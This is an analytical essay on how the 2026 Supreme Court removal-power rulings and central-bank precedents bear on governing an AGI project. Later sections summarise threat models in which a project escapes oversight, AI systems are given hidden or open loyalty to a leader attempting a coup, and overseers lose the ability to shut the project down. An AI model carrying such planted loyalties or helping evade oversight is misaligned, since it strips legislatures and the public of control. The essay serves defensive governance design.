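On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court issued two rulings that largely determine how independent an American AGI board could be. One of them, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. President Trump had dismissed two of its members in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for the same three causes that had applied to the atomic energy commissioners. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

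Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who cannot carry out the laws alone and so needs subordinates. If the president cannot dismiss them, they exercise presidential power without answering to the president, and voters no longer know whom to blame. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the First Congress created the first government departments and accepted that the president could dismiss their heads. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. In the majority's view, all of this is executive power, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it.

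Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution mentions no way of removing executive officials except impeachment, and that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision for ninety years. She expected dozens of agencies to lose their independence, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hastings-Woodhouse used that commission as a precedent for binding decisions about AGI, but it may now also be a precedent for presidential control.

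In *Cook*, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the Fed's board while she challenges her dismissal. Trump had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed, which she denies. By five votes to four, the Court held that the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, and that a social media post telling her to resign did not meet this requirement. It did not decide whether the accusation was true or whether it would justify dismissal. It set a "substantial threshold" for cause, because otherwise presidents could use any past mistake as a pretext, and governors would vote with that risk in mind.

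The majority also ruled that removal protection for Fed governors is constitutional. It relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which no president controlled. The president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin a national bank's credit. The Court concluded that the Fed continues this tradition of independence.

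The surviving protection is limited because the ruling allows Trump to try again to remove Cook if he gives her proper notice. News From The States reports that he called the decision "strictly procedural" and promised immediate action against her.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, where she wrote that the two decisions were in "serious tension". She did not see how history could support an exception for the Fed if everyone who enforces a law against private parties must, without exception, answer to the president. She also asked whether all of the Fed's powers over banks are closely enough tied to monetary policy, and whether history might justify other exceptions. Sotomayor, by contrast, accepted that the founders had wanted to keep some government functions away from politics, but saw no reason to stop at monetary policy.

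Roberts's method is at least consistent, since both of his opinions follow what the early Congresses did. They let the president dismiss department heads but kept the national bank outside his control. This does not answer Barrett's question about powers that the early banks never had, such as the Fed's power to impose penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks very much like what the FTC does. Her criticism seems largely right. The majority probably treated the Fed differently partly because it feared the economic consequences of putting the Fed's status in doubt.

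### Why the exception would probably not cover an AGI board

The Court tied its reasons in *Cook* to monetary policy, which makes them harder to apply to AGI. A lawyer for an AGI board could still argue that they fit, because politicians may prefer short-term gains to long-term safety and other countries will trust the project only if it looks independent. The Court added in a footnote that its ruling does not mean Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. Congress therefore can't expect to protect AI oversight by moving it into the Fed.

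History is also unlikely to support independence for an AGI project. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Supreme Court may require a founding-era precedent before it accepts other exceptions to the president's removal power. The closest eighteenth-century equivalent of a government AGI project is probably the Springfield Armory, which made muskets for the army and answered to the War Department.

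Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The three dissenters in *Slaughter* would let Congress protect many more agencies, so an AGI board would need to persuade two other justices. But it might not keep all three dissenters' votes. Sotomayor noted that the Court could still step in if Congress prevented the president from carrying out constitutional duties in areas like war and foreign affairs. Giving a board a veto over military use of AGI would come close to preventing the president from carrying out those duties.

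The result would depend on what kind of body Congress created.

| Body | Would removal protection probably survive? |
|---|---|
| A commission that makes rules for AI companies and penalises them | No, because its powers closely resemble the FTC's |
| The board of a government AGI project | No, especially if it decides on military use |
| An investigator who works for Congress, and who tests and reports but gives no orders | Yes |
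| The board of a private company | The ruling does not apply, because its members hold no government office |

The first row covers the commission that Sunstein proposed. The second row is slightly less certain than it looks. The clearest rule in *Slaughter* concerns agencies that act against private parties, while a board inside a government project would mostly direct government staff. But those staff would be carrying out a federal programme, and the Court expects the president to control such programmes.

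The third row is more encouraging because the Supreme Court distinguished executive power from powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which can belong to Congress. The inspector who checks an AGI project's secret decisions could therefore have job security if Congress, not the president, controls the post. The inspector could not order a halt, but a committee that controlled the project's budget could respond to the inspector's report.

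Congress could also protect a board's decisions without protecting its members from removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several remaining options, including supermajority votes and quorums (a minimum number of members who must take part). These work much better when the project needs the board's permission than when the board must step in to stop something.

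Suppose the law forbids a large training run unless five of seven members approve it, and three refuse. The president could dismiss all three, but the remaining four would still be one vote short until the Senate confirmed a replacement. If the law instead allowed the run unless five members voted to stop it, the same dismissals would leave too few members to stop it. A drawback of requiring approval is that ordinary vacancies could also hold up the project. The protection might also be brief, since a friendly Senate might confirm a replacement within days, and Congress would have to bar the president from filling the seats with temporary members.

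Another danger is that when the Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it normally strikes out only that protection and leaves the rest of the law in force. Congress might therefore give a board great power over AGI on the understanding that the board would be independent, and a court ruling could then put that power under the president's control. To prevent this, the law could require an act of Congress for each approval if a court ever strikes down the board members' protection from removal.

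These limits come from American law, and other constitutions differ. British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament, so Parliament could protect an AGI board as strongly as it liked, although a later Parliament could repeal the protection. Germany's constitution expressly allows an independent central bank. In 1993 its Constitutional Court accepted the independence of the future European Central Bank as a limited departure from democratic control, justified by the special case of money. A German AGI board would therefore need its own justification. The European Union's treaties protect the European Central Bank from instructions by any government but leave national security to each member state.

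### Four substitutes for removal protection

A president could promise in public not to dismiss board members. Richard Nixon's administration made such a promise in 1973, when the Justice Department issued a regulation barring the removal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, except for "extraordinary improprieties". Nixon had him fired five months later, after Cox insisted on getting tapes of White House conversations. A judge ruled the dismissal illegal, but Cox did not return.

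The promise still had some effect. Two senior officials resigned rather than fire Cox, and public anger forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, whom he agreed not to dismiss without broad support from eight congressional leaders. That prosecutor obtained the tapes, and Nixon resigned in August 1974. A public promise therefore works by making a dismissal politically damaging, which requires the public to notice. It would do much less to protect an AGI board whose disagreement with the president was secret. It also would not bind later presidents, since the Supreme Court held in 2010 that a president cannot give away a successor's power to dismiss.

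The second possibility is a self-regulatory body, usually modeled on FINRA, whose directors the president does not appoint. But American courts allow a private body to exercise government power only if a government agency supervises it. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm from the industry before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review the decision. The SEC's own members have probably lost their protection against removal without cause since *Slaughter*, so a president could try to influence an AI version of FINRA by pressuring the agency that supervised it.

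Self-regulation also depends on an industry with many firms. FINRA supervises more than 3,000, and honest brokers have a reason to fund that supervision because a scandal at one firm can drive customers away from the others. A dominant AGI project would have no comparable peers, so it would be supervising itself.

The third option is to protect the board through private law. In 2023 Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of its board. The trustees choose their own successors, and no president can dismiss them. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The public has no say in who the trustees are, so the trust insulates the board but provides very little accountability.

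OpenAI's experience shows how weak legal control can be in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had been replaced. Employees of a dominant project would have fewer attractive places to go, which might make its board stronger in a similar dispute.

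Private ownership offers some protection from the president. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ordered him to return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress could keep this protection and add some public control, as it did in 1962 when it chartered Comsat, a private satellite company, and let the president appoint three of its fifteen directors. The Second Bank had a similar structure, but Andrew Jackson still vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832 and the next year dismissed a Treasury secretary who refused to withdraw the government's deposits. A president could likewise threaten a private AGI project's contracts or its access to chips, even without the power to dismiss its directors.

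A treaty body would be the hardest of the four for one government to control. The European Central Bank is probably the world's most independent central bank, because changing its legal status requires every member state to agree. But its members are close allies, and it controls no weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it would have had to accept inspections while only the United States had nuclear weapons. Countries that are behind in AGI might object to a treaty body for the same reason.

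The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has narrower powers. It inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, but its agreement with the United States lets the US government exclude any site of direct national security significance. A similar exemption for AGI could exclude the most dangerous work from inspection. American presidents have also left arms control treaties without asking Congress. An AGI treaty would therefore need practical safeguards, such as spreading data centres across several countries so that the host country could not keep the whole project running alone.

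None of the four can fully replace removal protection. Private directors are the hardest for a president to dismiss, but they give the public the least control. A treaty body would take the longest to create, though partner governments would value it most.

### Where control is moving

The US government is already organising its AI policy around the president. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate that policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) names three co-leaders: the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice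 president and the Treasury secretary as members too.

Trump can now dismiss any of these people except the vice president, for any reason. Before *Slaughter*, the law would have protected the FTC chairman's seat on the commission, though not the chairmanship. Trump also chose an intelligence chief to lead the group, and an official responsible for learning about foreign threats is likely to see AI partly as a contest with foreign powers. But Clayton also has experience as a regulator. ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026) notes that he once chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA.

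The force is much better evidence of who would be in charge than of how strict they would be. Its announced tasks are coordination and consultation, including with consumer groups and religious organisations. A few days earlier, the leaders of several AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on four layers of safety controls. Trump called the agreement "self-policing and morally binding". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A later administration could dissolve the force as easily as Trump created it. But if one company pulled far ahead, this group would probably be the first to deal with it, and none of its members could safely refuse the president.

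### Who should answer for a security decision

There is a good democratic argument for this concentration of control. Decisions about war can kill thousands of people, and those who make them should have to face voters. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb may have been wrong, but voters in 1952 knew which party was responsible for it. An unelected expert board might refuse to deploy a defensive system before an attack, with disastrous results. Security decisions also require secret intelligence and knowledge of diplomacy, which AI specialists usually lack.

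This argument, like Roberts's reasoning in *Slaughter*, depends on voters knowing what the president has done and being able to respond in time. Voters cannot respond to a secret presidential order telling an AGI project to skip its safety tests, and a second-term president cannot run again.

Executive control of a dominant AGI project also carries a danger that control of ordinary weapons does not. Presidents depend on soldiers, analysts and civil servants, who can refuse illegal orders, resign or tell Congress. AGI could do much of their work, and it would follow whatever specification its developers had trained into it. A president who controlled the project could escape some of the checks that make presidential control acceptable, and might use the system to stay in power.

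The two concerns conflict less than they seem to, because an elected president can be responsible for using AGI even if some uses also need someone else's approval. Congress could forbid the project to spend money on a new military use unless the president and a second person, whom the president cannot dismiss, both agree in writing. After *Slaughter*, that person probably could not be an executive official. Congress cannot give the job to one of its own members either, because the Constitution does not let legislators carry out the laws. But it could require a judge's approval for some domestic uses, as it does for secret surveillance, and a vote of both houses to fund each major new military programme.

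A large training run takes weeks or months, and so does preparing to hand AI research to a new model, so there is enough time to ask for a second signature on either decision. The usual objection, that security decisions cannot wait, applies to emergencies. American presidents can order a nuclear launch alone because an incoming missile might arrive within half an hour. A cyberattack on an AGI project might move even faster, and the law could allow the president to act alone while one was under way.

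## Whether delegated power can be taken back

A law that lets a president act alone during an attack on an AGI project must also specify who can end that power. Ending an authority is different from reversing the decisions made under it. Congress could abolish the Fed and leave its past interest rate decisions in place, or keep the Fed and order it to undo its latest decision. With AGI, abolishing the board that approved an irreversible deployment would not undo the deployment's effects, and a powerful enough project might refuse to give up its authority.

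### How legislatures keep hold of central banks

The simplest way to take power back from a central bank is to pass a law. New Zealand's central bank had no vote when two governments changed its goals. The Labour government told it in 2019 to give employment the same weight as stable prices, and a new government removed the employment goal in 2023, as Salib and Ghazaleh recount in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (2025).

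Congress used to give central banks an expiry date. It chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 for 20 years. Renewal failed in 1811 by one vote in the House and by the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. The government then had trouble paying for the War of 1812, so Congress chartered a Second Bank in 1816, again for 20 years. That charter lapsed in 1836, after Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal.

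Richardson's *Political Foundations of Central Bank Independence* lists a limited lifespan among the features Congress chose for the Fed in 1913. The regional Reserve Banks received 20-year charters that would have expired in 1934, but Congress made them permanent in 1927, during an economic boom. If it had waited, it would have debated renewal just after thousands of banks had failed, when the deadline would have been most useful, and the Fed might not have survived in anything like its old form.

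The Second Bank is also the best example of a central bank fighting the government. When Jackson moved to withdraw the government's deposits in 1833, the bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, called in loans across the country, partly to protect the bank and partly to cause enough hardship to make Congress renew the charter. The bank also had Senator Daniel Webster, one of its main defenders, on retainer, and lent money to newspaper editors. Businesses failed, but many people blamed Biddle, and in April 1834 the House voted against renewal. Biddle lost even though he ran the country's largest bank, because the bank depended on merchants and politicians who could see what he was doing and turn against him.

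### Override clauses

Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom let the government overrule the central bank on a particular policy without changing the law.

| Country | What the government can do | What it must publish | How long the order lasts | Has a government used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Set the policy by a formal order, after trying to agree with the board | The order and both sides' statements, given to each house within 15 sitting days | Until the government ends it | Not by February 2024 |
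| Canada | Give the governor a written directive in specific terms | The directive, at once in the official gazette and soon afterwards in Parliament | For a period stated in the directive | Not by November 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Direct the Bank in "extreme economic circumstances" | The order, given to Parliament after the Treasury makes it | 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and three months at most | Not by January 2025 |

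Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* bars members of the monetary policy board from taking direction from anyone, including the government, but this rule is subject to the rest of the Act, which lets the government override the board if it formally accepts responsibility for the policy it imposes. The Australian Parliament sits for only about 65 days a year, so 15 sitting days can take nearly three months.

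The Australian government can overrule its central bank, but it had not used this power for 72 years when an official review recommended abolishing it, according to the Citizens Party (2024), a small party that wanted to keep the power. The government's bill would have removed it (Parliament of Australia, *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*), but the government agreed to keep it to win the Greens' votes (The Nightly, *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure*). The Australia Institute's *RBA Reform Bill* (2024) argued that the override only makes disputes transparent and does not reduce independence. This understates the effect on independence, because a board that knows the government can overrule it may give way before any dispute becomes public.

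Canada's clause came out of a public fight. *Don't Take It for Granted* (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025) describes how the government introduced a bill in 1961 to declare the job of the central bank's governor, James Coyne, vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, but Coyne resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, would take the job only if the law made clear who was ultimately responsible for monetary policy, and in 1967 Parliament added the government's power to give the bank directives. *Monetary Policy Governance* (Desroches, Kozicki and Simon, 2024) reports that in 1992 a parliamentary committee recommended keeping this power.

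The *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) does not require the government to give reasons for a directive to the Bank. But MNI's *BOC Needs Better Legal Protection Of Its Autonomy* reports that past governors have signalled they would resign if they received one, which would force a public explanation. Kronick and colleagues still worry that a government could abuse the directive power. They want the government to put a motion before Parliament first, so that opposition parties can question it and financial markets can react before the directive takes effect.

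The British power is the narrowest. *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), the part of the Bank of England Act that made the Bank independent, suspends the Bank's monetary policy objectives while an order is in force. The 28 days exclude long parliamentary breaks, so an order issued at the start of the summer recess could run for more than two months without a vote. The section does not forbid the Treasury from issuing another order when the first one ends.

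A broader power from 1946 lets the Treasury direct the Bank of England on anything except monetary policy, which the *Bank of England Act 1998* excluded. In Hansard's *Financial Services Bill Debate* (2012), Lord Sassoon, a Treasury minister, said that the Chancellor had felt unable to use this power even at the height of the financial crisis.

Governments may leave these powers unused because using them would be too embarrassing, or because central bankers avoid decisions that would provoke a government into using them. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the powers go unused in both cases. Either way, the clauses matter mainly because they settle who would win a dispute between the government and the central bank.

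The European Central Bank has no such clause. Its objectives are set in a treaty, and Salib and Ghazaleh point out that Britain's wording closely resembles the treaty's. Parliament can change the British version with an ordinary law, but all 27 members of the European Union must ratify a change to the treaty. If each had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the change would succeed only about a quarter of the time (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). Even so, the bank relies on national governments and courts to enforce its decisions, and the treaty would not protect it if they all stopped cooperating.

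### How an AGI project could outgrow its overseers

Biddle failed because he needed people who could refuse him. A dominant AGI project might stop needing them. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *AGI and World Government* that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. The argument needs five premises:

1. The project's leaders control what its AI systems do, which assumes that developers can reliably make the systems follow a specification.
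2. AI takes over the work of improving AI, and progress becomes fast enough to produce superintelligence soon afterwards.
3. The project can do this largely by itself, so most of the new ability stays inside it.
4. Superintelligence gives the project more economic, military or persuasive power than everyone else has.
5. Nobody stops the project before it reaches that point.

If all five hold, overseers keep their authority only if the project lets them. Forethought imagines a project that automates more than 99 per cent of the economy, quickly builds an army, and disarms other countries without bloodshed. Nobody could force such a project to give power back, though it could still choose to, for example by handing the weights to elected leaders.

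Somebody who gave each of the five premises a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. That is low, but the chance that the Fed could defeat Congress is much lower, at practically zero. Doubts about the first premise aren't reassuring, because if the leaders can't control their systems, the overseers probably can't either.

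### What the project would still need

Chips are the most obvious weak point. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten to cut off such equipment. But a cutoff would work slowly, because the chips already in the project's data centres would keep running. Cutting off electricity would be faster. The largest data centres use as much power as a city, so a government knows where they are and can disconnect them, unless they generate their own power. Both threats are strongest before the project has its own factories and power stations.

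Staff could also refuse to work, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. This check weakens as AI takes over the research. A project that needs 2,000 engineers has to keep most of them willing to work, but if AI reduces that number to 20, the project's leaders can choose them for loyalty.

Even a dominant project may have distant rivals, and how much protection they offer depends on the speed of progress. A competitor one year behind is a serious check if the most important advances take ten years, but it offers hardly any protection if they take three months.

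Slow diffusion is probably the best objection to the fourth premise. Superintelligence might design a better factory in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build it, and new weapons would still need testing. These delays give governments time to respond to economic or military power. Governments would have less time to respond to hacking and persuasion, which need only computers and an internet connection.

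Governments can also use force, so Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to escape control. The company's government starts out much stronger than the company and can monitor and seize it. A government project is harder to restrain because the head of government may be the person who wants to escape control, and a legislature has no army of its own to stop them.

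The second premise, about speed, matters most. Most of these checks will probably work if progress takes decades, but many will come too late if it takes months. A legislature has to design its controls before anyone knows how fast progress will be.

### Taking over one country

A leader could also escape control with a much smaller advantage. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a small group could seize power in its own country, where it would need to overcome only that country's institutions. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

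The first danger is open loyalty, in which a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The second is secret loyalty. A chief executive could tell the project's AI researchers to build a hidden allegiance into the next model, and that model could pass it on to its successors. The army could eventually buy systems with the same allegiance. The third is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the best AI capabilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy for themselves.

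A single dominant project makes all of this harder to prevent. When several projects are about equally advanced, one developer's systems can check another's. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside it understands its methods well enough to look for hidden loyalties, and an audit by its own AI systems would prove little, because those systems might have the same loyalties. The project would also have less reason to share its best models, since no competitor could take its customers.

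Forethought does not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to buy systems that obey the law. Experiments with hidden triggers show that developers can plant a fault that ordinary safety training misses, but they don't show that a planted loyalty could survive several generations of models and serious attempts to find it. The argument that AI systems could be made openly loyal is stronger, because a president could ask for obedient systems and justify this as military discipline.

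A project might not need a coup to keep its power if its government came to depend on it. Forethought compares this to governments that are funded by oil and so have less reason to listen to taxpayers. If one AGI project paid for most public spending and ran the country's defences, legislators could still vote to shut it down, but the country would lose its defences and most of its public funding.

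### When insulation protects the wrong people

The protections that make a central bank independent could make an AGI project harder to control. An independent income stops politicians from punishing a central bank for an unpopular decision, but it would deprive the legislature of its easiest way to stop an AGI project. Long terms could protect board members whom the project has deceived or recruited, and private meetings could hide the first signs that managers are ignoring their instructions.

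A board that is resisting short-sighted politicians may look the same from outside as one that is helping a project escape oversight, because both refuse demands from elected officials and say that the officials do not understand the technology. A legislature can tolerate this uncertainty about a central bank because it can find out the truth later and change the law, but it may not be able to do that with AGI.

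The safest response is to insulate the people who can stop the project and keep the project dependent on others. A board with the power to refuse training runs could have a guaranteed budget and long terms for its members, while the project would need a yearly vote on its funding and separate approval for each large delivery of chips. If the board can only refuse, capturing it would remove one obstacle but would not give the project's leaders any new authority.

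### Authority that expires

With an expiry date, the project ends unless its supporters win a vote to continue it, so opponents don't have to win a vote to stop it. Forethought recommends that the first AGI project begin under an explicitly temporary arrangement, partly because people will know more later about how to govern it.

The precedent for taking back delegated power is Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites. Its temporary agreement of 1964 guaranteed the United States a majority of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any one member to 40 per cent. The United States gave up control partly because it wanted other countries to keep using and paying for the system. An AGI project might no longer need its partners by the time its agreement came up for renewal, so they would be renegotiating when they had the least bargaining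 power.

It would be better to make authority expire before each large increase in capability. The project could have permission to run models that score up to a certain level on dangerous-capability tests, and would have to win a new vote before training any model expected to score higher. Managers might then underestimate what the next model could do, so someone outside the project should make the forecast.

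Renewal can also become automatic. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it every year more than 45 years later. If hospitals and the armed forces relied on the project, legislators would be afraid to let its authority lapse. After several good years they might abolish the deadline, as Congress did for the Federal Reserve Banks in 1927. A lapse would also achieve nothing if the staff kept the machines running, so the law would have to give someone outside the project the practical means to turn them off.

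### Overrides, and who might capture them

An override for AGI should require publication, as the central bank clauses do, but 28 days is too long to wait for a legislature's approval if AI is greatly speeding up research. The Australian and British governments can also act first and inform Parliament later, which is reasonable for an interest rate but not for an irreversible deployment. For such a deployment, it would be much safer to debate the order beforehand, as Kronick and colleagues propose.

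The greater danger is that someone uses the override for their own ends. A president who could direct the project in an emergency could declare an emergency and order the project to help the president stay in office. Copying the British clause directly would be especially dangerous, because it would suspend the board's safety mandate just when someone was under pressure to ignore it. Elected officials should therefore be able to stop the project quickly, but should need a legislative vote to make it do something the board has refused.

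The power to stop the project can be abused too. Whoever held it could threaten a shutdown unless the project did them favours, and a foreign government might bribe or blackmail that person. The project could also persuade the holder never to use the power, which would be easiest if officials relied on the project's own models for advice about whether to intervene. Publication helps against threats and bad orders, but it can't reveal a decision to do nothing. One remedy is to give this power to two institutions chosen by different people, such as a court and a legislative committee, and let either use it alone.

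### Dividing control of computers and models

Forethought would also spread control inside the project. Different teams would handle different stages of development, and several people would have to approve any access to a model that lacks safeguards. Staff would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone who changed the weights would leave evidence. Outside the project, auditors, legislators from several parties and other parts of government would have access to powerful models, so that no small group had them to itself.

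Forethought would share planning abilities broadly but limit military ones to a few public bodies, because wider access makes leaks more likely. It also wants the armed forces to buy AI from several independent developers. That would be nearly impossible with a dominant project, because other developers' AI would be much worse. Letting several companies sell the project's model would not help, because if the model had a secret loyalty, every company's version would have it too.

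Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but replies that removing some would require other people's consent, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. This is persuasive for opportunists. Against a leader who plans ahead, the safeguards mainly provide warning, which helps only if someone outside the project can still shut it down.

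### Several governments as owners

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, would give several countries the ability to take back delegated power. The United States would own the project with eight other founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are essential to making advanced chips. Members would agree not to train the most powerful models outside the project without permission. A permanent agreement would replace the initial one within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

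The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including the model's specification, deployment and release of the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade five of its eight partners.

The founders' consent is essential because the voting rule alone might not stop the United States from deciding everything by itself. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but would get no votes. If they bought the full 23 per cent, and the two-thirds threshold counted only voting shares, the United States would have at least 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is just enough to pass. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' consent, so the United States might be able to decide everything alone under that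 text.

MacAskill therefore adds physical controls. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require six of the nine to agree.

These controls make it much harder for one government to take the project, but they have gaps. A model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, and a host government with access to the machines might copy it then. Even with the weights split, the project's engineers would still know how to train a new model, and the host could order them to do so on the half of the computers it controlled. McCallum's objection applies here too, because the treaty moves the commitment problem to whoever guards the buildings.

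Suppose each of the nine founders could use the switches alone to shut everything down, and each had a 2 per cent chance per year of doing so without good reason. The chance of at least one needless shutdown would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent a year. Requiring six founders to agree would nearly eliminate such mistakes, but it would let four block a shutdown that was urgently needed. Since a data centre can restart after a false alarm, it seems better to require only two or three founders to agree.

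Joint ownership protects the partners from one another better than it protects everyone else. Forethought concedes that outside countries would find it harder to restrain a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain than to restrain a single government. MacAskill proposes giving these countries a share of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty, but they would have no way to shut the project down.

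Even the partners could find that they were no longer able to shut down the data centres. To test this, they should shut down each one for a few hours every year, on a date the host does not choose. If the host's officials made excuses or the machines stayed on, the partners would know they had a problem while they could still withhold chips.
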